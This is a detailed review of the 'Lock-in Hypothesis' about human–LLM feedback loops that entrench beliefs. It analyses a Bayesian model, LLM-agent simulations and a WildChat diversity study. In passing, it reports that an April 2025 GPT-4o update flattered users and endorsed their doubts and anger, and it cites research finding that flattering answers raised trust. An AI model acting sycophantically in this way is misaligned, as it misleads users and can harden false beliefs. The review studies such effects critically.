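# The Lock-in Hypothesis: whether feedback between people and language models entrenches beliefs

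## The hypothesis and the mathematical model behind it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn beliefs from the text and judgments that people produce. Some people change their minds after reading a model's answers, and developers then train the next model on what those people go on to write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) conjectures that this feedback loop "will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs", and that opposing evidence will then do little to change them.

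Models learn from people at two main stages. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Preference learning comes later, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as largely affecting style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

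Earlier models now influence both stages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable webpages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, based on their privacy policies, six large US developers all appear to train on users' chats by default. Users' reactions can also change a model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout, and its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the ratings likely amplified this behavior. These findings show that the links of the feedback loop exist, but not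 how strongly the loop transmits beliefs.

Lock-in here means a state in which a belief or value has become dominant and so persistent that contrary evidence hardly changes it. The hypothesis holds only if three easily confused claims are all true: ideas become less varied, beliefs become false, and beliefs become irreversible. None of these implies the others. Nearly everyone now agrees that the Earth orbits the Sun, so views on that question have become less varied, but the shared belief is true. A false rumour can spread through a town and be forgotten within a week. A person can hold a false belief for life while their neighbours hold different ones.

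### The Bayesian model

Qiu and colleagues begin with N agents, human or artificial, who all try to estimate one unknown number, μ. In every round, each agent makes its own observation of μ, which is right on average but has a random error with variance σ². Each agent forms a private belief from its own observations alone. Its estimate, μ̂, is the running average of those observations, and its confidence is the estimate's precision, p, which is the reciprocal of the estimate's variance. After t rounds, p equals t/σ², so private confidence grows by the same amount each round.

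Agents also take in what others conclude. They never see one another's private beliefs. They see aggregate beliefs, in which each agent has already combined its own observations with what others told it. Write ν̂ for the aggregate estimate and q for its precision. The update rules are:

q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

ν̂(t+1) q(t+1) = μ̂(t+1) p(t+1) + W [ν̂(t) q(t)]

Every letter except W and t stands for a list with one entry per agent, and the lists multiply entry by entry. The upper rule adds up the precisions, and the lower rule averages the estimates, weighting each by its precision. W is the trust matrix, a table of the weights that each agent places on every other agent's aggregate belief. A trust of 0 means that the agent ignores the other, 1 means that it counts the other's stated precision in full, and a number in between means that it discounts that precision. Suppose an agent has an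 estimate of 5 with precision 10, and learns of another agent's estimate of 7, also with precision 10. At a trust of 1, it moves to 6, with precision 20. At a trust of 0.5, it moves to about 5.7, with precision 15.

For a chatbot and its users, the authors take one AI and N−1 people who do not talk to each other:

| Weight given by | to the AI | to each user |
|---|---|---|
| the AI | 0 | λ₁ |
| each user | λ₂ | 0 |

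Here λ₁ stands for the strength of preference learning and λ₂ for users' trust in the AI.

Adding precisions in this way is correct only when the two bodies of evidence are separate. Here they overlap, because the AI's aggregate belief already contains each user's own, but users are unaware of this and treat the AI as an outside source. Suppose every user starts with one unit of evidence and the AI with none. The AI collects λ₁ units from each of N−1 users, and each user then takes λ₂ of that total, so one trip round the loop multiplies the evidence by g = (N−1)λ₁λ₂. After many trips a user seems to have 1 + g + g² + … units, although nobody has observed anything new. This sum levels off at 2 if g is 0.5 and at 10 if g is 0.9, and it grows without limit if g is above 1.

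The theorem depends on the spectral radius of W, which is roughly the factor by which the matrix multiplies confidence per round in the long run. When it is below 1, every agent's aggregate belief converges to the truth with probability 1. When it is above 1, the probability of convergence to the truth is zero for at least one agent. With one AI and its users, a full loop takes two rounds, so the spectral radius is the square root of g. Lock-in therefore occurs when (N−1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, and the probability of convergence to the truth is then zero for every agent. An appendix extends the result to trust that differs between users and changes slowly over time.

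The theorem holds for the aggregate estimate ν̂, the one used in the proof. The paper mistakenly states it for the private estimate μ̂, but μ̂ is a running average of independent, unbiased observations, so it always converges to the truth, whatever the trust matrix.

"The Lock-in Hypothesis" gives an example with 101 agents, 100 of them users. The product then exceeds 1 whenever both trust values exceed 0.1, so people and AI could each discount the other's stated precision almost tenfold and still lock in. The paper also reports numerical simulations of the equations, with 15 runs at each of three values of g. At g = 0.9, the group's belief converged toward the truth. At 1.0, it still tended toward the truth, but with excessive confidence. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value.

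### How wrong the group ends up

"Wrong" in this theorem means not exactly equal to μ, so an estimate of 10.01 is wrong if the truth is 10. Qiu and colleagues do not calculate the size of the error, but it can be calculated from their equations, and knowing it changes how one should interpret the result.

We can replace the matrix with a single number ρ, the amplification per round. The earliest observations have gone through the feedback loop the most times, so they have the most weight. In the long run, the weight of the observation from round r is proportional to ρ⁻ʳ. These weights add up to 1/(ρ−1), and their squares add up to 1/(ρ²−1). Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives (ρ+1)/(ρ−1), the number of equally weighted rounds that would produce the same accuracy. When g is 1.1, ρ is about 1.049 and the group in effect learns from about 42 rounds, compared with 3 when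 ρ is 2.

Forty-two rounds from a hundred people provide a lot of evidence. With 101 agents and equal trust values, the typical error left at g = 1.1 is about a fiftieth of the scatter in a single observation. If the population stopped there, its belief would be accurate enough for most practical purposes, even though it would be false in the theorem's sense.

The main harm is that later evidence hardly counts. In the same example, all observations from round 101 onward together have less than 1% of the final weight, while the group's confidence keeps growing exponentially. The model holds μ fixed, but if the true value changed at round 101, the group's belief would barely move. The model also assumes independent errors, which largely cancel across a hundred users. If a misleading news report misinformed all of them in the opening rounds, averaging over users would not remove the error, and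 later observations would have too little weight to correct it.

So the model gives strong grounds for thinking that lock-in is irreversible, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the locked-in beliefs are seriously false. In the model, diversity loss, a fall in the variety of ideas across a group, doesn't distinguish lock-in from ordinary successful learning, because agents' beliefs converge on the truth below the threshold and on something else above it. This matters because the paper later uses diversity loss as its early sign of lock-in in real ChatGPT conversations.

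*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also applies its claim to moral and political values, and gives slavery and racism as examples of harmful convergence. But there may be no true value μ for these, in which case "converges to the truth" has no meaning. Only the model's weighting carries over, under which whatever people happened to think early on dominates the outcome.

### Trust in large groups, and outside checks

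The trust needed to cross the threshold falls as N grows. At a million users, the two trust values would need to be only a little above 0.001. Qiu and colleagues note in a footnote that very large groups do not automatically meet the condition, because people trust each member less as a group grows. They suggest that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

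The footnote is more important than its placement suggests. Suppose the AI has a fixed total trust, Λ, to divide equally among its users. Then λ₁ is Λ/(N−1), and the condition for lock-in becomes Λλ₂ > 1, regardless of the number of users. If Λ is 1, the AI gains no more confidence from all its users together than one average user has, and lock-in requires λ₂ > 1, meaning that people treat the AI as more certain than it is. In the paper's example, the AI's confidence instead increases with every user it learns from. Either assumption could fairly describe a given training process. The paper doesn't measure λ₁ or λ₂ for a real system, so it leaves open whether today's chatbots meet the condition for lock-in.

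The general theorem applies to people as well as machines, so human groups offer a rough check on it. If eleven colleagues all give one another's opinions a trust above 0.1, their spectral radius is already above 1, the condition for lock-in, yet committees do sometimes change their minds. Presumably people discount an argument they have heard before, or trust each person less in a larger group. The hypothesis depends on whether they do the same with a chatbot, which seems to stand outside the group.

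A later paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), removes runaway confidence from its model and still finds harm. It makes each person's trust weights sum to one, so that beliefs always settle on a consensus, and measures how far that consensus lies from the average of everyone's initial information. The paper then looks for ways of weighting the AI's training data that would improve learning across a whole range of social segregation and reliance on AI. A range of such weightings exists if the AI updates slowly, but practically none exists if it updates too fast, because the AI keeps feeding the group's existing distortions back to it. People in this model observe the world only once, at the start, so it cannot show whether a settled group would resist new evidence.

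Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that some forces work against lock-in, such as human fact-checking and model abilities that do not come from people. They leave open how these forces interact with the feedback loop. Part of the answer follows from their equations. Adding observations alone does not prevent lock-in in a group above the threshold, because private evidence grows by a fixed amount each round while confidence from the loop multiplies. Lowering the trust values does help, for example when a user remembers that the chatbot learned from people like them, or when a developer gives less weight to feedback that echoes an earlier model.

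A model's independent abilities help in the same way if they replace users' opinions as the basis for its answers. Lambert describes a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks whose answers developers can check. It works well for mathematics and programming but is much less useful for topics like abortion or immigration, where no such check exists.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, put the checks into the threshold. In their model errors spread between people, enter the AI's training data and return. Errors die out only if the following quantity is below 1:

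(1 − v) × [(1 − a)s + a(1 − f)]

Here v is the share of error that verification removes each round, a is the share of information that people get from AI, s is how strongly social networks amplify errors, and f is the share of AI error that a filter catches. If s = 1.5 and a = 0.3, for example, verification has to remove about 26% of error per round to keep the system stable without a filter, and about 5% with a perfect one. The equations show that a feedback loop between people and AI can be stable with enough verification, but they are an approximation that holds when beliefs are near the truth, and nobody has yet fitted these values to a real society.

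### Personalized models

Qiu and colleagues reject the idea that replacing one shared chatbot with a separate model for each user would solve the problem. They write that personalization "merely shrinks" the echo chamber, from one for everybody to a small one for each user, and that lock-in can occur with any number of agents.

Under the paper's threshold, lock-in between one person and one AI requires λ₁λ₂ > 1, because N−1 is 1. If both trust values were 0.11, a hundred users who share a model would lock in, but a single pair would fall far short of the threshold. Personalization therefore makes lock-in harder if λ₁ stays the same. If the AI instead has a fixed total trust and gives all of it to one person, personalization makes lock-in no harder.

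Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the echo-chamber view. They model writing style. Each writer drifts toward the style of an AI assistant but also feels a constant pull toward a preferred style of their own, while the assistant learns from some mixture of that writer's text and everybody's. In simulations with 100 writers, diversity after 200 rounds rose steadily with personalization, from about 0.057 when the assistants learned only from the population as a whole to 0.171 when each learned only from its own writer. (The measure is the average distance between two writers' styles, and 0 means that all write alike.)

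This follows from the formulas. Suppose every writer gives equal weight to their preferred style and the assistant's. With a shared assistant, any two writers' styles end up half as far apart as their preferred styles. If two-thirds of the feedback is personal, they end up three-quarters as far apart. If all of it is personal, they end up just as far apart, because each writer's assistant has converged on that writer's preferred style.

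This is the small echo chamber that Qiu and colleagues describe. The two papers conflict less than they appear to, because Thejaswi and colleagues measure differences between people, whereas the echo-chamber objection concerns what happens to each person. A population can stay varied even if each member hears only their own views repeated. For writing style that may be a good outcome, since there is no correct style to find. For beliefs about the world, the drawback is lower accuracy. In the Bayesian model at g = 1.1, a user alone with a personal AI ends up with a typical error of about a ninth of the scatter in one observation, against a fiftieth for the hundred users who share an AI. The solitary users err in different directions, though, so they still disagree with one another. The diversity result also depends partly on the assumption that writers' preferred styles never change, however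 long they use the assistant.

A middle course between one model for everyone and one for each person is a model for each topic. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a single global AI with local ones, each of which learns about one topic from the group that has first-hand knowledge of it. In their two-group model, the local systems bring beliefs closer to the truth on every topic than people would get without AI, and replacing them with a global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The local systems help because they learn from people who know the subject, whereas a chatbot that learns only from its own user has no such group to learn from.

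## The simulation of 100 agents and one shared adviser

The Bayesian model treats a belief as a number. To explore what might happen when people and a chatbot exchange opinions in words, Qiu and colleagues used language models to simulate both 100 users, called agents, and the one adviser they all consult, called the authority. The agents run on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. According to the main text, so does the authority, but an appendix lists Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for that role.

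The agents hold opinions on four claims posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state a view and invite others to dispute it. The first claim is that public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016, and the second is that population decline is great for future generations. The third is that *Citizens United*, a 2010 Supreme Court ruling on political spending, is the worst thing to happen to American politics. The fourth is that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

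In each round, an agent first states its belief to the authority, which also receives other agents' beliefs and replies with its own. (The main text describes the authority as seeing all the agents' beliefs, but each consultation in the printed transcripts includes only five.) The agent then compares the authority's belief with its own and writes a new belief. Its instructions describe the authority as an expert and assign a level of trust in it, such as "slightly elevated" or "moderately high", but the authority's only information is the agents' beliefs and whatever its model learned in training. As in the one-AI version of the Bayesian model, agents never talk to one another.

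The researchers had another model, Grok-3, pick two opposed statements on each topic as the ends of a scale from 0 to 1. After each round, GPT-4.1 placed each agent's written belief on that scale.

On the Ginsburg question, the agents began with opinions from Reddit, which formed two peaks and averaged about 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all the agents were near 0.9. The transcripts show one agent reversing its position in a single round without receiving any new facts. It began by believing that Ginsburg's "pride cost her legacy". The authority received two other beliefs that criticized her and three that defended her, and answered that her decision reflected "resilience and dedication". The agent, whose trust was only slightly elevated, then wrote that her resilience justified her decision to stay.

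Another agent, which thought her decision was selfish, received its own belief back word for word as the authority's. It wrote that the authority had confirmed its view, and it adopted a harsher one. This is a small example of the double counting in the Bayesian model. However, the authority's printed reply to that agent was milder, so the repetition may be a fault in the program.

Beliefs ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics, and Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions. They describe some agents switching sides and some hedging, for example by moving from blaming Trump's lies for worse discourse to blaming "societal, political, and media factors". They also describe groups converging on what the paper calls extreme viewpoints.

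The scale may explain why hedging and extremism both appear, even though they seem to conflict. For Ginsburg, one end is the view that her refusal to retire was a catastrophe. The other end is the view that staying was a personal choice and does not diminish her legacy, which many moderate people would agree with. A score near one end therefore shows agreement with a particular statement, which need not be extreme.

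### How much the design decides the outcome

Some narrowing would occur in almost any simulation of this kind. The authority's prompt is to choose one belief "out of all existing beliefs", in fewer than ten words, and a group whose members only copy each other loses variety by chance. Suppose each of 100 agents adopted the belief of a randomly picked agent in every round, with no adviser and no persuasion. The chance that two agents hold different beliefs would fall by 1% per round, to about 13% of its starting value after 200 rounds. The simulated agents also reword beliefs, which adds back some variety, so this calculation is a baseline for comparison, not a prediction.

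The agents' own instructions contribute to the same effect. They forbid the answer "it's a complex issue" and require an unambiguous stance, again in under ten words, whereas real users can stay undecided.

Such wording can matter a great deal. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) placed copies of the model Grok-4-Fast on a grid of 25 positions, where each copy revised its neighbours' statements about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They scored each statement as −1, 0 or 1 and measured the variance. After eight rounds, the variance averaged 0.36 over the 21 runs where the instructions asked for a statement the group would accept, and 0.57 over the 21 runs where they asked for the model's own opinion.

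Qiu and colleagues had a similar problem in an earlier simulation, where users consulted a tutor and then added to a shared list of statements, of which the program kept only the top 100. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list. The topic was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. This stopped happening when the researchers removed the 100-statement limit, and they concluded that the limit had probably caused it. They dropped the design and described the failure in an appendix.

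However, chance and instructions do not explain everything. On population decline, one group went from strongly agreeing with a position to strongly disagreeing with it. Under random copying, a view that 80% of agents hold at the start takes over the group 80% of the time. The Bayesian feedback loop also favors early opinions. The reversal therefore suggests that the language model introduced a bias. AI would still be influencing belief, but the danger would differ from the one in the hypothesis, because people would be drifting toward the model's bias rather than becoming more certain of their own views.

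A control run in which the authority could not see the group's beliefs could separate these explanations. If the agents still converged on the same view, convergence would not require a feedback loop. The paper describes no such run, so the simulation does not isolate the loop's effect.

The simulation also leaves most of the hypothesis untested. The four claims are largely value judgments, so nobody can say whether the agents converged on a false answer. In a numerical variant in the appendix, which does have a true answer, the group settled on a wrong value with too much confidence. However, that variant mostly repeats the equations with a language model in the AI's place. The simulation doesn't test irreversibility either, because no new evidence enters after the first round. The researchers acknowledge this and say that future simulations should give agents fresh evidence as well as the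 authority's opinion.

### Whether language models can stand in for people

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested the step that such simulations depend on, in which someone reads another person's opinion and revises their own. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale. Participants read three comments from r/ChangeMyView on each topic and then answered again, which produced 1,173 pairs of answers. Six language models had to predict each second answer from the first answer, the same comments, and the person's demographic and personality data.

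Five of the six models showed no consistent lean in either direction, but they often misjudged individuals. The average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, on a scale that spans only four points. When the models also had to guess people's first answers, all six produced second answers that differed systematically from the real ones.

The models also all chose neutral positions too often. They changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with those of the people they were simulating.

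The second bias matters most here, because agents that change their minds too readily tend to converge faster than people. An experiment by Rieger and Roesler, which Pohl and colleagues cite, also found that language models moved toward advice far more readily than people and rarely kept their first judgment. Each model in the UK study also tended to be swayed by the same comments whichever person it was simulating, whereas the real participants disagreed about which comments were convincing. A hundred copies of one model are therefore less varied than a hundred people, even if they start with different opinions. The bias toward neutral answers works against convergence on extremes, but the 100 agents' instructions forbade the most obvious neutral answer.

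The simulation started realistically, with opinions from Reddit. But its 100 agents then went through 200 rounds, and Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which errors in one round distort the starting point of the next.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many language-model agents influence one another. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs by unknown bands, and ran it with 168,480 agents across 13 language models. Each agent picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, while a control group could not, a comparison that the simulation of 100 agents lacks.

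Visible counts shifted recommendations away from the control group's choices in all 13 models. The average shift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which compares two distributions), was about nine times as large as among people in the original experiment when songs appeared in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular came first. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones did, but the language models did not consistently recover in this way.

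The comparison with humans is rough because people in the Music Lab listened to different songs and downloaded them. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the most popular songs came first. The study did not include GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model without step-by-step reasoning, but models without such reasoning generally herded more. The simulation of 100 agents therefore probably overstates how fast people would converge and understates how well they would recover.

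### Groups that mix people and AI

A few experiments have begun to mix people and AI, as real populations do. Gaubert and colleagues also ran their red-meat experiment with people alone, and with people and AI in equal numbers. The final variance was 0.45 for people alone and 0.20 for the mixed group, where answers denying the health risk disappeared. The researchers interpret the lower variance as reduced polarization and suggest that AI may help people reach consensus. Under the lock-in hypothesis, the same reduction would count as a loss of diversity and a possible warning sign. Both interpretations are premature, because the researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They also did not retrain the model on the group's statements, so the experiment covers how people and AI influence each other but not how a model changes from one version to the next.

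Experiments with stories give conflicting results. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), stories became less varied in AI-only networks and more varied in mixed ones, which ended with the greatest variety. According to Hashemi and colleagues' summary, Shiiku and colleagues (2026) also found that AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups better balanced variety with creativity. But in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), repeated revision reduced variety among human stories and slightly increased it among AI ones, though the human stories were much more varied overall. Mixing people with AI does not reliably narrow a group's ideas, at least in fiction.

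### Experiments on people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people into an AI and back into other people. The researchers showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

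A new group then judged faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before the interaction, they had answered "more sad" 50% of the time. During it, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad" 56% of the time on average (Cohen's d of 0.84, conventionally a large effect) and 61% of the time in the last block of trials. When the researchers replaced the network with people who had learned from the first group's answers, the bias did not grow.

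Part of the AI's influence came from its label. Participants changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, but in only 11% when another person did. When Glickman and Sharot presented other people's answers as an AI's, the rate rose from 11% to 32%. This supports the assumption that people give extra weight to what they take to be an AI's judgment, though it does not measure the trust value λ₂ in the Bayesian model.

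The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. It reproduced a 3% tilt toward "more sad" when it was trained on otherwise correct answers, but answered "more sad" every time when it was trained on random answers with the same tilt. The network was a small image classifier, and a chatbot trained on a vast range of data may not exaggerate opinions in the same way.

The face experiment tests influence from people to AI and from AI to people, but only once in each direction. It ends before a second network can learn from the people the first one influenced, so it does not show whether the bias would keep growing. It also tests quick judgments of faces, which people may give up more easily than political or moral beliefs.

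The same paper shows that AI can also reduce error. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. When an algorithm gave answers about 25 percentage points too high, their estimates rose by about 2 points. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both effects were equally strong. The researchers fixed the algorithms' answers in advance, so this experiment tests only the influence of AI on people.

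A chatbot may gain its users' trust by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which flattering answers made people trust the AI more and made them less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. In the Bayesian model, λ₂ would then rise when the AI repeats people's own opinions back to them, bringing the group closer to the threshold for lock-in.

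But AI can also weaken false beliefs. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Like the dot experiment, it tests only AI's influence on people. It shows that a chatbot can weaken beliefs that have resisted correction elsewhere, if it argues against them instead of repeating them.

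## The test on a year of real ChatGPT conversations

The experiments on people end before a chatbot learns from anyone it influenced. Qiu and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the full feedback loop in WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with ChatGPT models. Its creators ran a website that gave people free access to the models in exchange for permission to share their chats. The release they used contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year that began in April 2023.

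During that year the website replaced its versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the stronger model, twice each. If each new version has learned from recent users and repeats their ideas back to people, users' messages should gradually become less varied, and a new version should speed this up. The second prediction could be tested at only three of the four switches, because the dataset has no GPT-4 conversations from July to November 2023, when the other switch happened.

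### From messages to a diversity score

Some developers had connected their own applications to the free site, and these applications repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. To filter these out, the researchers removed 97,809 conversations, about 12% of the total, because each shared its first 75 characters with more than 75 others.

The researchers used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "computer" or "environmental protection". They told it to include related ideas as well as explicit ones. In the example they gave it, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it, and the sample answer includes "conspiracy theory" as a related concept. Some concepts may therefore reflect the model's associations more than the user's thinking.

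A clustering algorithm then arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups near the root. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The main results cover only these value-laden concepts, because the researchers worry most about lock-in there.

To measure variety they devised lineage diversity, a score from 0 to 1. Take two concepts at random from a set of messages and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If B is the number of concepts in that branch and T is the number in the whole tree, the score is:

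D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

The average covers all pairs of concepts. Unrelated concepts meet only at the root, where T/B is 1, so a set of unrelated concepts has a diversity of 1. If all the concepts are identical, B is 1 and diversity is 0. In a tree of 10,000 concepts where every pair meets in a branch of 100, T/B is 100. The logarithm of 100 is half that of 10,000, so diversity is 0.5.

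Because the formula averages before taking the logarithm, a few very close pairs can outweigh many distant ones. Suppose 1% of pairs in the same tree are identical and the rest are unrelated. The average of T/B is then 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 101, and the score is again about 0.5. One concept that makes up a tenth of all mentions is enough to produce this, since the chance of drawing it twice is 1%. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, a share of about 2% would be enough.

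Repeated prompts therefore have a large effect on the results, and the filter misses any template that fewer people used or that begins with the part that varies. In the published results, the diversity of all concepts in GPT-3.5-turbo conversations fell over the year when templated messages were included but rose when they were removed.

### The two hypotheses and their results

The first hypothesis is that the diversity of concepts in users' messages falls over time. The second is that the trend turns abruptly downward when a new GPT version, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

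To test the second hypothesis, the researchers used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to diversity before a switch and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed at the switch. Most other influences, such as users' growing experience, change gradually and should not change the slope suddenly on a particular day.

A rising curve can bend downward and still rise, but more slowly, so a downward bend does not necessarily mean that diversity fell. In a summary for general readers, Qiu and colleagues describe "noticeable and sustained drops" in variety right after new versions appeared. That wording suggests that diversity fell, which a change of slope does not establish.

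The researchers repeated each analysis with five other measures of diversity. A p-value below .05, the usual threshold for significance, means that a result at least as strong as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Main measure | Other five measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trend over the year | Down (p < .05) | Down, but not always significantly |
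| GPT-3.5-turbo, trend over the year | Up (p < .05) | Two up, two down, one not significant |
| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Turns down (p < .05) | All turn down significantly |
| Switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Turns down (p < .05) | All turn down |
| Switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Turns down (p < .05) | One turns down significantly, four not significant |
| Individual heavy users, effect of each switch | Down (p = .07) | All down, two significantly |

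The first hypothesis holds for GPT-4 and fails for GPT-3.5-turbo on the main measure, so a year of wide use did not reliably narrow what people wrote about. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their tasks between the two models, but they concede that this would not explain the large difference in value-laden concepts. They also suggest that people were finding more uses for the models, which would raise diversity.

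The evidence supports the second hypothesis more strongly. All three switches show the predicted turn on the main measure, although the evidence for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 depends on the measure used.

The comparison within individual users is the most demanding, because it removes the effect of different people joining or leaving. It covers some of the most active 1% of users, with 181 people on the main measure, and controls for time, language, conversation length and how far each person was into their own history with the site. The two significant results come from measures that the researchers treat as secondary, because those measures ignore how closely topics are related. Everyone in the comparison went through the same few switches, so an outside event near one switch could affect all 181 people. Studying more switches, rather than more users, would solve that problem.

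The test may also not have been fully independent. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version, Qiu and colleagues write that "observations of diversity loss in real-world ChatGPT usage data" prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the researchers tested their idea partly on the data that had suggested it. No other team appears to have published a replication. A larger release of WildChat now runs to July 2025, but many of the requests in its later months are automated.

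### Topics are not beliefs

The concepts in a message show what a person asked about, but not necessarily what they believe. Two users who disagree about abortion both contribute the concept "abortion". If a chatbot persuaded one of them to adopt the other's view, lineage diversity might not change. A population could also come to agree on every moral question while discussing a wider range of them.

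Qiu and colleagues reply that diversity loss is a weaker condition than lock-in and serves only as an early indicator. They base this partly on their simulation, in which diversity fell as the agents converged. But in the simulation they scored the position each agent took on a question, whereas in WildChat they measure which subjects come up. The simulation therefore gives little reason to treat a narrower range of subjects as a sign of converging beliefs.

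The kinds of requests people made also changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, classified conversations in the larger WildChat release up to August 2024. Requests to generate text grew from 22.8% of conversations to 55.3%, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. A request for a story about a crusade may involve religion and politics, but it reveals little about the user's own beliefs. A shift from questions to stories could therefore raise or lower the diversity score even if no one's beliefs changed.

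People also word their requests differently as they get used to chatbots. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 public ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The biggest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from prompts that state the desired action explicitly to prompts that leave the model to infer it. A program that extracts concepts from these less explicit messages has less to extract, even if the user has the same thing in mind.

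### Other reasons for a trend to bend

The second hypothesis attributes the downward turns to newer human data, but a new version can also differ in its style, the length of its answers and what it refuses to discuss. Any of these can change what people ask next. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version learned from more recent human data, but they do not show what data any of the three was trained on. A later training cutoff would suggest newer web text, though new user ratings could enter through preference learning without changing the cutoff. Isolating the effect of human data would require a version that changed in other ways but learned nothing new from people.

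Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began experimenting again with how they phrased requests. Moving between those models is a bigger change than a version update, but an update could prompt similar experimentation with topics on a smaller scale. If that experimentation then faded, it would look like a downward slope after the switch. Qiu and colleagues answer a similar worry, that users rush to try particular things when a version is new, by pointing to their within-user comparison, which tests for lasting effects. On the main measure, however, that comparison has a p-value of .07.

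Outside events are harder to exclude. Qiu and colleagues argue that rival companies' launches did not coincide with these updates. They also used the dates on which the site switched models, usually later than OpenAI's release dates, which makes it less likely that publicity about a release caused the bend. But school holidays, elections and wars also change what people write about, sometimes quickly. GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, named for 13 June 2023, may have reached the site around the start of the summer holidays, when many students stop asking for help with essays. The researchers acknowledge that such events can confound kink designs based on time. They call their results "early-stage evidence" and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops."

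The population of users can change too. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024. The population as a whole changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A steady flow of newcomers could explain a gradual fall in diversity, but not a sudden change in the trend. The comparison within users addresses this objection directly. Its result may be weaker because part of the overall pattern came from changes in who was using the site, or because the sample was smaller.

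People's habits narrow as they gain experience with a chatbot, even when no new version is released. The long-term users that Zhu and colleagues studied had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations. But they did not become more like one another. The average distance between different users stayed at about 0.156, on a scale where 0 means identical wording, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one person's successive requests. If a shared chatbot had been drawing everyone toward the same habits, the distance between users should have shrunk.

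This finding is evidence against convergence in how people write. It doesn't show whether their ideas converged, because Zhu and colleagues removed the subject matter before comparing phrasing. They also report that each WildChat user's successive requests became more similar in subject matter. But users kept making new kinds of request at a steady rate, about two for every three conversations, so they apparently repeated the form of their requests more than the content.

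### From chat logs back into models

The feedback loop also requires models to learn from conversations like these. Qiu and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI trained on WildChat, and they argue that it did not need to, as long as people used WildChat roughly as they used GPT models elsewhere.

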